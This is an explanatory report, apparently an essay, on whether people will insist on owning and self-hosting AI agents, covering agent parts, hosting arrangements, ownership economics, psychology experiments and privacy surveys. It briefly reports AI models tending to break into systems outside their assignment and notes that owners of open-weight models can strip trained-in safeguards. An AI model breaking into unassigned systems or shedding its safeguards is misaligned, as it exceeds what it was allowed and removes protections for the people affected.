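# Will people insist on owning and controlling their own AI agents?

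## What it means to own or control an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as files, a browser or email. The consumer agents that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic launched in the autumn of 2026 are hosted, meaning that the model and its software run on the provider's servers and the user reaches them through an account. Meta's agent, Muse, came out on 8 September. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up and that about a quarter used it on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*). The alternative is self-hosting, which means running the software on a machine the user controls. The open-source program OpenClaw lets people do this with an agent.

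Whether people will insist on running their own AI agents depends partly on what they can own. An agent is made up of parts, and a person can own some of them while a company owns the rest.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It has no mailbox and keeps nothing between calls. Software called the harness turns it into an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the basic harness as a loop that sends the model a prompt, carries out the action in its answer, feeds back the result and starts again. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes the relation as "Agent = Model + Harness". A working agent also has things that persist from task to task. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools, lists a memory, a knowledge base and the user's credentials. All of this runs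 on somebody's hardware. So there are five parts to consider: the model's weights, the harness, the memory and files, the hardware, and the accounts and credentials. Control of each part depends on who can read it, change it, move it and switch it off.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The company behind a closed model keeps them to itself, so customers have no copy to use when the company retires the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also bars customers from copying, modifying or reverse-engineering its models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run and retrain it, move it to another machine and keep using it after the developer has lost interest. Owners can learn little from reading the weights about why the model answers as it does, but the ability to change them is valuable. Owners can even change any safeguards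 that the developer trained into the model to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components. Four determine what the agent can do: the planning of steps, the context and memory the model receives, the tools it can call, and its standing instructions. Two more set limits. A sandbox restricts which files and networks the agent can reach, and permissions determine what it may do within those bounds without asking. For example, an agent could delete a folder of unpaid invoices without leaving its sandbox, but tighter permissions would prevent this. The last two components check the agent's output and keep long runs going.

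Control of the harness matters because it accounts for much of an agent's ability. Gertler and colleagues report that on the coding test SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% in the commercial harness Cursor, though the comparison covered only 50 tasks and did not hold computing effort equal. A tighter comparison on 169 tasks found that one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness also affects safety. In preliminary experiments on one evaluation, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could be more than 100 times lower with its production harness and instructions than with its research set-up.

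A person who runs their own harness can read it, rewrite it, copy it and stop it, but they may not use these powers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, noted in its first *State of Open Source AI* report that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time.

The dispute over ownership is sharpest over memory, which holds the user's preferences and summaries of earlier work. In LangChain's *Your harness, your memory*, Harrison Chase describes an email assistant that had learned Chase's preferences and tone over several months before it was accidentally deleted. A new assistant made from the same template was so much worse that Chase had to teach it everything again. Chase argues that whoever controls the harness controls the memory, and distinguishes three degrees of dependence. In the mildest, a conversation is stored on a model company's server, and the user cannot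 resume it with another company's model. In the next, a closed harness leaves files on the user's machine in a form that no other harness can use. In the worst, a service keeps the whole harness and all long-term memory on its own servers. This dependence is real, although LangChain has a commercial interest in warning about it because it sells an alternative to such services.

Users can store a file on their own disk and still not control it. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the open-source company Mozilla.ai, describes how OpenAI's system can compress a long conversation into an encrypted item. A developer can store that item and send it back to OpenAI, but cannot read it or translate it for another company's model. A plain-text summary can transfer the conclusions, but not the model's accumulated reasoning. Doing without the locked format can reduce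 performance. OpenAI reported that keeping hidden reasoning and compressing the context raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Users have even less control over memory in a hosted assistant. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users correct or delete saved memories and shows some of the sources behind a personalised answer, but warns that these may not include every factor. Moving memory between companies is at an early stage. *Own the memory, not just the model* cites Google's March 2026 tool for importing memories into its Gemini assistant and a standards group on agent memory that started in June, but concludes that importing memories into a service is still easier than exporting them.

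Whoever runs the hardware can normally read what passes through it and can always turn it off. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, each have their own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to watch the work (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Meta's agent, Muse, runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer on a company's server, which also holds the user's data (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). A dedicated machine separates each customer's data from other customers' but doesn't by itself prevent Meta from accessing the data.

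An agent uses its user's accounts and credentials, such as passwords and keys, to act in the user's name. A self-hosted agent commonly keeps these credentials in an ordinary file, and *MalTool* points out that any tool the user installs inherits the agent's access to that file. Holding the credentials therefore brings risk as well as control. That control is also incomplete, because someone else runs each account. An email company can lock a mailbox, and a bank can refuse a payment, whoever owns the agent.

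### Five arrangements

Five arrangements of these parts cover most of the practical choices. Two of them involve an inference provider or confidential computing. An inference provider is a company that runs models on its own servers and charges for use. Confidential computing means running software on a remote machine built so that its operator cannot read the data.

| Arrangement | Model weights | Harness and memory | Hardware that runs the model |
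|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | Provider's, closed to the user | Provider's; the user can edit some memories | Provider's |
| Self-hosted harness, rented closed model | Model company's, closed to the user | User's, apart from encrypted state that only the model company can read | Model company's |
| Self-hosted harness, open-weight model at an inference provider | Open to anyone; the inference provider runs a copy | User's | Inference provider's |
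| Fully local agent | User holds a copy | User's | User's |
| Hosted agent under confidential computing | Usually the provider's | Provider runs the harness but cannot read the memory | Provider's or a cloud company's, sealed against its operator |

In a hypothetical household, two adults share a mailbox. Their agent goes through the mail each morning, drafts replies, pays bills under $200 and asks before paying anything larger. This week's mail includes an electricity bill, a plumber's invoice and a letter from a clinic with a test result.

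With a hosted assistant, the provider receives all of it. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Digital Applied (2026), connecting a Gmail account may create an indexed copy of the mail and keep it in sync, so the clinic's letter may now exist in two companies' systems. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, automated systems and human reviewers look for content that breaks the rules. OpenAI's terms also allow it to suspend an account for a breach, for legal reasons or because of a risk of harm, with a right of appeal. It can discontinue the whole service with notice and a refund of unused prepayments. The provider's access also protects the household in some ways. Riley reports that actions touching a user's accounts must first pass an automatic check, and that a monitoring system can pause or stop an agent over a safety concern.

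Suppose the household installs OpenClaw at home and rents a closed model. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* puts the minimum at 4 gigabytes of memory and 20 of storage, which is low because the heavy computing happens elsewhere. The $200 rule is then stored in a file in the house, but the agent still sends the clinic's letter to the model company every time it needs to interpret it. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the company may use such content only to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its policies, and not to improve its products.

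The model company also keeps control of the model, including its price and who can access it, even when users control their own harnesses. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run outside harnesses on their Claude subscriptions, though they could still use the models by paying separately, as Axios reported in *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* describes facing a bill of $25 to $50 a day and finding it unacceptable. In May, Anthropic again let subscribers use outside harnesses, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

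If the household switches to an open-weight model at an inference provider, somebody else's server still processes the clinic's letter, so the household gains no privacy beyond whatever the new provider promises. But if the provider closes the account or drops the model, the household can buy the same model from a competitor or download it.

A fully local agent reads the letter on a machine in the house, using a local model (an open-weight model on hardware its user controls). No AI company sees the text or can withdraw the service, but the email company still holds the original and the bank still sees the payments. Nobody outside the house checks whether the agent makes mistakes or whether the household uses it to send fraudulent invoices.

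Under confidential computing, the agent again runs on the provider's servers, but the provider cannot read the clinic's letter there. The provider can still raise the price or shut the agent down. Meta has planned something of this kind for its Muse agent, but Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch*, reported that Muse launched without its "Confidential VM" feature, which was due later in the year.

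The arrangements can't be ranked from less control to more, because they protect against different risks. Renting an open-weight model protects a household against losing its agent, but doesn't stop the provider from reading its data. Confidential computing keeps the data private, but the household could still lose the agent. A person who worries only about privacy may therefore not need to own anything, and a person who fears losing a familiar agent may be content to let someone else's server process their mail.

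### Ownership in law, in practice and in feeling

Legal ownership is often the least informative of the three. Under OpenAI's terms, the household keeps its rights in its inputs and owns the outputs, including every drafted reply. OpenAI owns the service, and the household may not transfer its rights under the agreement. With an open-weight model, the household owns the computer and has a copy of the weights, but its rights to the weights depend on the developer's licence.

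Practical control of an agent means being able to read it, change it, move it and switch it off, and a person can have this without legal title, or legal title without this. Chase's assistant ran on LangChain's own platform, but the company's rights in it were no help once the memory was gone. "Control" can also mean either directing an agent's work or controlling the data it stores. OpenAI tells users of its agent "you're always in control", and there is some truth to this in the first sense. One early tester's agent noticed an unbilled job, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. Privacy International questions the claim in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* because it worries that such tools will store data beyond the user's reach, which an approval button does not prevent. People who tell a survey that they want control over an agent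 may mean either sense, but only wanting control of their data gives them much reason to run an agent themselves.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. A household might well feel this way about a hosted agent that it has named and corrected for a year. If so, the feeling could keep people with a provider just as easily as it could lead them to host their own agent.

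### What "insisting" would have to mean

Nearly everyone will say yes to more control if they don't have to give anything up for it. In Mozilla's survey of more than 950 developers, buyers gave priority to licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%), but naming a priority on a questionnaire doesn't require giving anything up. Insisting on owning an agent does, and there are three things a person could give up.

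People may give up money or time to control an agent. Suppose a hosted agent costs a household $20 a month and a self-run agent that works equally well costs $35. If the household picks the self-run agent for the sake of control, its willingness to pay for control, meaning the most it would pay, is at least $15 a month. Cellini (2026), in *My year with agents*, describes a year of crashed installs and late nights at the command line, but still refuses to keep a "second brain" on "rented land".

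Running your own agent can also mean accepting worse performance. Suppose a self-run agent costs the same as a hosted one but misses four more bills a year, each with a $25 late fee. A household that still prefers the self-run agent gives up $100 a year in expected payoff. Economists call such a sacrifice a control premium when people make it to keep a decision in their own hands. *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes moving years of ChatGPT conversations onto a home computer running GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model. Hetzscholdt added the local model without giving up the hosted one, since ChatGPT helped throughout and, according to the article, wrote the recap. The move is therefore not a clear case of accepting a weaker model for the sake of control.

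Both tests require agents that differ only in who controls them. Someone who runs a local model because it is cheaper, or because they enjoy tinkering, is not insisting on control and will switch when a hosted service becomes cheaper or more enjoyable. It also matters which part of the agent the person is paying to control. A household might pay to keep its memory files at home but not care who holds the weights.

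The last and strictest test is refusal, meaning that the person will use an agent they control or none at all. The 10 million people who set up Muse without its strongest privacy feature did not refuse, though their number doesn't show what they would have paid for more control. People who do refuse are harder to find, since usage figures look the same whether a household keeps every agent out of its mailbox because it cannot own one or simply has no use for an agent.

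## Theory and laboratory experiments on the wish to own and control

A household that pays an extra $15 a month to run its own agent may want protection against what a provider could do later, or it may simply like being in charge. A household that wants protection will stop paying once a provider offers good enough guarantees, but one that likes being in charge might keep paying regardless, or might get the same satisfaction from a hosted agent that follows instructions well.

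### The rights a contract leaves open

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) bases an economic theory of ownership on the fact that contracts can't cover everything that might happen. A contract can give someone specific rights over another party's asset, such as the use of a machine on Tuesdays. The owner keeps the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide everything the contract doesn't mention. In the paper's example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book and later learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention another run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it and can hold out for a larger share of the profit.

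The provider of a hosted agent, like a printer who owns the press, has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. OpenAI's terms give the household some specific rights, such as ownership of the agent's outputs, but the provider decides next year's price, the model behind the agent and most of the rules on what the agent may do. Anthropic used this kind of right in April 2026, when it stopped its subscriptions from covering use through outside harnesses.

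Grossman and Hart's model shows why residual rights matter even before anyone uses them. On the first of two dates, each party makes investments that are worth more inside the relationship than outside it. On the second, the owner of each asset decides how to use it, though the parties can still bargain. Each party's benefit depends on its own investment and on the decisions about both assets. A contract can't fix the investments, decisions or benefits in advance. Because bargaining costs nothing and both parties know the same facts, they always reach an efficient decision on the second date, whoever owns the assets. But ownership determines how they divide the gains, so a party that expects to lose part of its gains will invest too little on the first date, when no bargain can correct it.

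People invest in an agent by teaching it. Suppose a household could spend ten hours teaching its agent to handle bills and letters, and values its time at $24 an hour, so the teaching costs $240. The agent would then save it an extra $400 over the next year. If the household can take the agent's memory elsewhere, it keeps the whole $400 and comes out $160 ahead. If the memory works only on the provider's system, the provider can raise its price once the teaching is done. If the two then split the $400 equally, the household gets $200 for $240 worth of work and loses $40 by teaching the agent.

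Real providers have less freedom than this. A company with millions of subscribers doesn't bargain with each of them, and a price rise aimed at loyal users would put off new ones. Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as a single episode, and note that reputation may help enforce unwritten agreements when people deal with each other repeatedly. They also assume that both sides foresee the problem, but a household may not think about leaving until it wants to leave.

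In this theory, giving one party the residual rights also takes them from the other, who then has less reason to invest. Control should therefore go to the party whose investment would suffer most without it. A provider invests far more in improving a model than any household invests in teaching an agent, so under this theory, most households have little reason to own the model. They have a much better reason to own the agent's memory, where their own work accumulates. A household that could export that memory in a usable form would have most of the protection it needs without running anything at home.

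### What makes something feel like "mine"

Economic theory of this kind treats control as a means to an end, but psychologists have studied the feeling of ownership in its own right. In *Toward a theory of psychological ownership in organizations*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2001) propose that employees come to feel that an organisation, or something in it, is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it intimately and investing themselves in it. Their 2003 paper, *The State of Psychological Ownership*, traces the wish for this feeling to people's desire to be effective, express their identity and have a place to dwell.

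People can feel that they own things nobody can legally own. An earlier working paper, *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, cites observations of young children who believed that a nursery rhyme was "theirs" if they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission. It also warns that the feeling can make people possessive, as when a manager won't share information or authority.

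All three routes are open to a household with a hosted agent. The household directs the agent every morning, learns which letters it misreads and spends months correcting it. Self-hosting extends each route, since the household can also read the harness, rewrite it and spend weekends repairing it. The theory therefore predicts that self-hosting adds some feeling of ownership, but not how much or whether anyone would pay for it.

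### Valuing what one has and what one builds

The best-known evidence that ownership changes how people value things comes from experiments with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to a random half of their participants and then let participants buy and sell them. About half of the people who valued mugs most would have started without one, so about half of the mugs should have been sold. Significantly fewer were sold each time. When participants traded tokens with an assigned cash value, trade reached the predicted volume, so the effort of trading could not explain the low mug sales. Sellers wanted about $7 for a mug, while buyers would pay about $3, according to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect*.

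This gap is called the endowment effect. It is usually attributed to loss aversion, meaning that giving up a mug feels worse than failing to get one. Sellers were also richer than buyers by one mug, which could also explain the gap. To test this, Kahneman and colleagues added a third group, who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money. These people had the same prospects as the sellers but valued the mug roughly as the buyers did, so the difference in wealth explains little of the gap.

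Other challenges are more serious. In 2005, the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reproduced the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices with a conventional design, then made it disappear by training participants in the pricing procedure, giving them paid practice and keeping their decisions anonymous. This suggests that confusion about the task produced at least some of the original gap. The psychologist David Gal has proposed that inertia, rather than loss aversion, explains the gap. According to Wikipedia's summary of his account, people have only a vague idea of what a mug is worth to them, so at a range of prices neither buyers nor sellers see much reason to trade.

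Loss aversion and inertia both favour whatever agent people already have. For the 10 million people who set up Meta's Muse, that is a hosted agent. The endowment effect could make people who run their own agent at home more attached to it, but it gives Muse users no reason to start running one.

Building something can also raise its value to the builder. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had people assemble storage boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets. Among the 52 participants in the box experiment, those who assembled their own box bid 63% more for it than others bid for an identical ready-made box, according to Coglode's *We'll pay disproportionately more for something we've helped create*. Alfred's *IKEA Effect* reports that people in the origami experiment bid an average of $0.23 for their own amateur work, while other people bid $0.05 for it. The folders also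 expected others to share their high opinion of it.

In later work on the effect, Mochon, Norton and Ariely note that builders might pay more for ordinary reasons, such as the appeal of owning something unique and the fun of designing it. But they report that people overvalue their own creations even after experiments control for such benefits, and they connect the remaining overvaluation with feelings of competence. That explanation would fit the effect's most important limit, that it vanished when people failed to finish the task or took their creation apart again.

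A self-hosted agent is much harder to build than a storage box. NeoAcademic's *Unfolding the IKEA Effect* (2011) noted that the experiments used only simple items, and asked whether the effect might explain why open-source enthusiasts love software that the general market resists. If it does, the effect's weakness for unfinished work should matter a great deal. Someone whose agent crashes during installation has worked for hours and has nothing to be proud of, and an agent that breaks with every update is never quite finished. Some people persist anyway, as Cellini did through a year of crashed installs. But the IKEA effect can raise an agent's value only after someone has built it, so it can't explain why self-hosters began. It may help explain why they stay loyal and why they overestimate how much everyone else would like to join them.

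### Paying to keep a decision

The experiments with mugs and boxes concern possessions. Other experiments have measured what people sacrifice to keep making a decision themselves, which is closer to the premium a self-hoster might pay for control.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) reports a quiz experiment with 108 participants, mostly students. In the main version, each participant previewed questions from their own quiz and a partner's, and estimated the chance that the person assigned each question would answer it correctly. They then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if the participant later answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if the partner answered a different question correctly. Someone who gave themselves a 50% chance and their partner a 55% chance would lose $1 in expected payoff by betting on themselves.

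In the working paper, participants bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. If they had cared only about money and had accurate beliefs, they would have done so 50% of the time. Because many were overconfident, the prediction based on their own beliefs was 56.3%. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%, and a preference for control explains the rest. The gap between actual and predicted betting is larger in the published version (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), where participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, against a prediction of 56.4%. In both versions, the average control premium is 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets. In the working paper, this was $0.62 to $1.19 per choice, depending on the method of calculation.

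Participants varied widely around this average. By the more cautious method, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule gave up no money either to keep control or to avoid it. Another 18 gave up an average of $3.02 to keep it, and six gave up money to hand it over. When one bet was more than 20 percentage points more likely to pay out, which made it worth over $4 more, participants almost always took it, even if that meant giving up control.

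Some of this premium may reflect uncertainty about the partner, since people know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and many dislike betting on unknown odds. In one condition, Owens and colleagues told participants how the partner had scored on an earlier quiz, how sure the partner felt and how many people had previously answered the question correctly. Across all choices, the extra betting on oneself fell to 0.4 percentage points. But the average premium calculated person by person rose. The two measures differed because a few people who often bet on their partner pulled down the overall figure. The condition had only 26 participants, too few to establish whether better information about the other party would reduce the demand for control.

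*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) used a more elaborate design to rule out such explanations. A "principal" started with the right to run a project, which meant choosing between two versions of it and deciding how much costly effort to put in. More effort made success more likely. The principal could hand this right to an "agent", here another participant, who would favour a different version. Each principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to put in for them to hand over the decision. At that level of effort, the principal was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away.

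Bartling and colleagues then turned each side of this indifference point into a plain lottery, with the same payoffs and probabilities but no mention of who made the decision. On average, principals valued the lottery based on delegating 16.7% more than the one based on keeping control. They would have valued the two equally if they had cared only about the money, so they had required a better deal before giving up control. This premium was positive for 83% of the 69 principals and negative for 16%. It appeared in all ten versions of the game and grew with the stakes. Measured by expected payoff instead of the principals' own valuations, it was 7.1%.

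The average premium for control was roughly the same in the two experiments, but most principals in Zurich paid for control, while most quiz-takers in Delaware did not measurably do so. Distrust of the agent is an unlikely explanation for this difference. The Zurich agents did have interests of their own, but Bartling and colleagues found that the premium was larger when those interests were closer to the principal's.

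Suppose a hosted AI agent saves a household five hours a month. At $24 an hour, that time is worth $120, or $100 after a $20 subscription. If the household values a self-run agent less than the hosted one, it would accept the self-run agent for the sake of control only if the difference in value is no more than its control premium.

| Laboratory measure | Most the household would give up per month |
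|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues, by expected payoff | $7 |
| Owens and colleagues, cautious method | $8 |
| Bartling and colleagues, by principals' own valuations | $14 |
| Owens and colleagues, less cautious method | $15 |
| Owens and colleagues, only the 18 people who paid for control | $38 |

A self-run agent that costs $15 a month more would be just acceptable at the top of the average range. If it also needs an hour of upkeep each month, the extra cost rises to $39, which is too much even for a household like the 18 keenest participants. A 15% premium would cover that cost only if the agent were worth about $260 a month, and an 8% premium only if it were worth nearly $490. These figures assume that the premium keeps growing in proportion to the stakes. Bartling and colleagues found this within their experiment, but the average participant earned about $80 in total, and nobody had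 to pay again the next month.

A more basic problem with applying these numbers to AI agents is that participants paid to rely on themselves instead of another person. Anyone who lets an AI agent sort the mail has already delegated the work, whether the agent runs at home or in a data centre. The laboratory premium might therefore count against using any agent, and the part that favours a self-run one could be much smaller than the table suggests. But the experiments deliberately left out practical reasons for wanting control, such as privacy, and people may pay separately for those.

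A small amount of control may also be enough for many people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model to help. Participants were considerably more likely to rely on the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and how far they could adjust them made little difference. A provider could offer that much control with a settings page and an approval button. A self-hoster who can rewrite the entire harness has far more control, but the result gives little reason to expect most people to pay for the extra control.

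### Who feels they own work done with AI

Researchers have also tested feelings of ownership directly with AI systems. They have mostly asked whether people feel they own the work they produce with an assistant, rather than the assistant itself.

AI help usually weakens people's feeling that they own what they write. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with an AI writing coach. On a 7-point scale, felt ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Writing with AI also took about 0.9 points less mental effort. Because each kind of help came with a different kind of document, some of the drop in ownership may be due to the documents. For example, a cover letter full of stock phrases might not feel very personal even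 when written without AI.

The same study has firmer evidence on personalisation, because the researchers assigned it at random. Half of the participants supplied a sample of their earlier writing, and GPT-4o extracted five features of their style from it and used them to shape its suggestions. This raised felt ownership by 0.43 points, somewhat less than half of the drop, even though these participants also accepted more of the AI's text, by about five percentage points.

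Ownership fell much further when people had no say in the wording. In Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), *Optimized but Unowned*, 470 people wrote a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals, while the others retyped word for word three goals that GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflection. The AI's goals scored higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals, averaging 4.69 out of 5 against 3.70 for people's own. But people felt less ownership of the AI's goals, averaging 4.19 out of 7 against 6.22 for goals they wrote themselves. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of the others. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help.

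This is an extreme case, because few people would adopt an AI's goals without changing a word. Users tend to feel more ownership when they contribute more. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made it tedious to submit a short request for a story. Unless users wrote more, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider as many as 225 times. The 29 participants wrote longer requests and felt more ownership of the stories, but also more frustration. They always used the ordinary interface first, so practice could account for part of the change. In a further experiment with 30 people, AI-generated ideas for expanding the requests made them longer still without increasing ownership, which suggests that length itself did not cause the earlier increase.

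In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), the closest of these experiments to building one's own agent, Claude Sonnet 5 built small apps to help people walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Of 300 participants, one group got apps based on their stated interests, one could ask for up to three revisions, one got both and one got neither. A fifth group used a standard app. Personalisation alone raised felt ownership by 0.42 standard deviations compared with the group that got neither. The opportunity to revise had no detectable effect, and people who made more revisions felt less ownership.

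These results are weaker than they look. The comparison on ownership was exploratory, and the generated apps did no better than the standard one on any preregistered outcome. The people who revised most may have started with the worst apps. Revising also gave people poor control, because the model rebuilt the whole app after each request without access to the current version or the user's earlier requests. Ahmed and colleagues also cite earlier work by Draxler and colleagues that found the reverse, that influence over a text increased people's sense of ownership and personalisation alone did not. The evidence that people can feel they own something merely because it suits them is therefore mixed.

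In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe, in their own words, one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Only 52 people completed the survey, largely from the researchers' own networks, and most were heavy AI users. They felt ownership when they led the work and lost it when they only approved what the AI had done. One wrote of being "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". Another felt no responsibility for a codebase they didn't understand, and people who ask an AI to write their harness and never read it may feel the same way.

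But people don't want to own everything. In the same survey, respondents often disowned routine emails, lookups and formatting, and one said they would rather not have had to do such work at all. Much of what agents do is work of this kind, and people don't need to feel that they personally paid the electricity bill. They may even give up money for help that reduces their sense of ownership. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants felt less ownership when an AI wrote for them, yet accepted lower pay to have its help.

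### From feeling ownership to running an agent

These findings are weak evidence that people will want to host their own AI. The AI experiments used models hosted by companies: GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues), GPT-4.5 (Joshi and Vogel), GPT-5.2 (Chi and colleagues) and Claude Sonnet 5 (Ahmed and colleagues). Any increase in felt ownership occurred without participants being given control of a model, a harness or a machine. Several of Wei and colleagues' respondents had adapted an AI so thoroughly to themselves that they thought of it as "their AI", but they described adapting it through instructions and samples of their work.

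A provider can make customers more attached to its service by letting them name an agent, teach it their style and correct it. A household that has spent a year training a hosted agent has put in the kind of labour that raised the value of the storage boxes, and it will probably want more to give the agent up than a newcomer would pay to get it. Grossman and Hart's theory makes this more serious, because the year of training is an investment that may be worth little elsewhere and so strengthens the provider's bargaining position over price and rules. The same training makes the household feel that the agent is its own, which could reduce its demand for actual ownership.

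Feeling that a hosted agent is theirs could also make people want to run their own if the provider suddenly changes its behaviour. They would have more reason to resent the change than people who regard the agent as a rented tool, and the reactions of users who lost a familiar model are evidence on whether such resentment leads people to run their own. A hosted agent also wouldn't satisfy everyone. The people who paid most for control in the quiz experiment might still want to be able to turn the agent off themselves, and people who need to understand a thing before they can call it theirs may want a harness whose code they can read.

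None of these experiments compares a hosted agent with a self-run one. A direct test would give everyone the same agent with the same memory and settings, run it on a provider's server for half of them and on their own machines for the rest, and then offer both groups money to switch. If both groups wanted about the same amount, that amount would reflect attachment to the agent. Only the extra money wanted by people using their own machines would be a premium for running it themselves.

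## Surveys and choice experiments on privacy and control

Surveys of AI users bear more directly than the laboratory experiments on the choice between a hosted agent and a self-run one, because they concern real assistants and the companies behind them. But most of these surveys are about privacy, which is only one reason to run an agent at home, and most of the answers have no consequences for respondents. A choice experiment is a somewhat stricter test, because respondents have to give up one thing to get another, though only hypothetically.

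### What AI users would pay for a promise

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou recruited them in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighted their answers to match the ages and education of American AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7%, Microsoft's Copilot for 4% and Grok for 2%. Meta AI, DeepSeek and Perplexity had less than 1% each. Everything else, including any local models, made up about 2%. These figures count only main assistants, so they would miss a local model that someone uses alongside a hosted one. Using several assistants is common, and about 43% of respondents deliberately sent different tasks to different services.

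Each respondent then made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou set each feature at random, so its effect can be separated from those of the others. Zou also tied the choices to tasks the respondent used AI for, some more sensitive than others.

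To turn the choices into dollars, Zou used a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives every plan a score. The score adds up a coefficient for each feature the plan has, plus the price multiplied by a price coefficient, which is negative because people dislike paying. If two plans have scores A and B, the model puts the chance that someone picks the first plan at

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

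where exp is the exponential function. Plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and the first plan's chance rises as A pulls ahead of B. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that best predict the choices people made.

A coefficient has no natural unit, but dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the price change that would cancel the feature's effect. The effects on people's choices give nearly the same amount. A promise of no human review raised the chance that people picked a plan by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by about 1 point, so a price increase of $11 to $12 a month would cancel the promise's effect. Zou's more exact figure is $11.20.

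| Promise | Effect on chance of being chosen | Average value per month | Value for non-sensitive tasks | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | +11.6 points | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | +6.7 points | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on conversations | +3.1 points | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The model predicts that if a plan without human review cost $11.20 more than an otherwise identical plan with it, half of the choices would still go to the cheaper plan. Price was the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%, ahead of human review at 29%.

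Respondents minded a person reading their conversations nearly four times as much as a company training on them. Zou suggests they were thinking of an employer, a contractor or a government official, though the experiment didn't vary who the reader was. For the household whose agent reads a letter from a clinic, the worry is probably that a person will read it too. A guarantee that no employee could ever open the letter would deal with most of that worry, and confidential computing is designed to provide it on a company's servers.

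A fully local agent would keep all of these promises. Zou's model adds the values of features together, so the package would be worth $20.63 a month on average and about $26 for highly sensitive tasks. That is more than the extra $15 a month that the household's self-run agent costs, but less than the $39 it costs once an hour of upkeep is included. The comparison also favors the local agent by assuming that the hosted plan has human review, training and advertising. Against a hosted plan without advertising or training, the local agent would be worth only $11.20 more a month, which is less than even the extra $15.

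None of the plans ran on the user's own machine, so Zou's figures measure the value of a company's promise, not of control. Someone who trusts the promise would have no reason to pay extra for a machine that no company can reach, but someone who doubts it might pay little for the promise and much more for the machine.

The choices were also hypothetical. People often spend imaginary money more freely than their own, and Zou treats the dollar figures as relative values, not market prices. Zou works for Profound, which does business in the AI assistant market, so there is another reason for an independent replication.

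Zou's estimates leave out the choices in which respondents took neither plan, so they describe only people who would accept one of the plans and don't measure refusal. Respondents' reasons for not using AI for particular tasks are more informative. The main reason was concern about data for personal advice, distrust for companionship, and cost for coding, work and looking things up. Some people therefore avoid using AI for personal matters because of concern about their data, though they might also avoid an agent they ran themselves.

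### Concern, knowledge and action

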